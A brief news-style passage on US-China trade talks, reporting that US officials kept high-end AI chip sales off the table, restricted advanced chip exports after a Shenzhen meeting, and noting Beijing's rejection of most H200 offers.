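Chip access was not part of the bargain. Greer said the September talks did not cover even the possible sale of a small quantity of high-end chips under licence, and called such chips "the crown jewels of American technology", according to ABP Live's *Trump Hails ‘Very Productive’ Talks With Xi Jinping, Says ‘Tremendous Things’ Ahead*. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China. Washington could still offer H200s, but Beijing was already rejecting most of them. Washington refused to discuss the high-end chips that might have persuaded Beijing to accept limits on AI.
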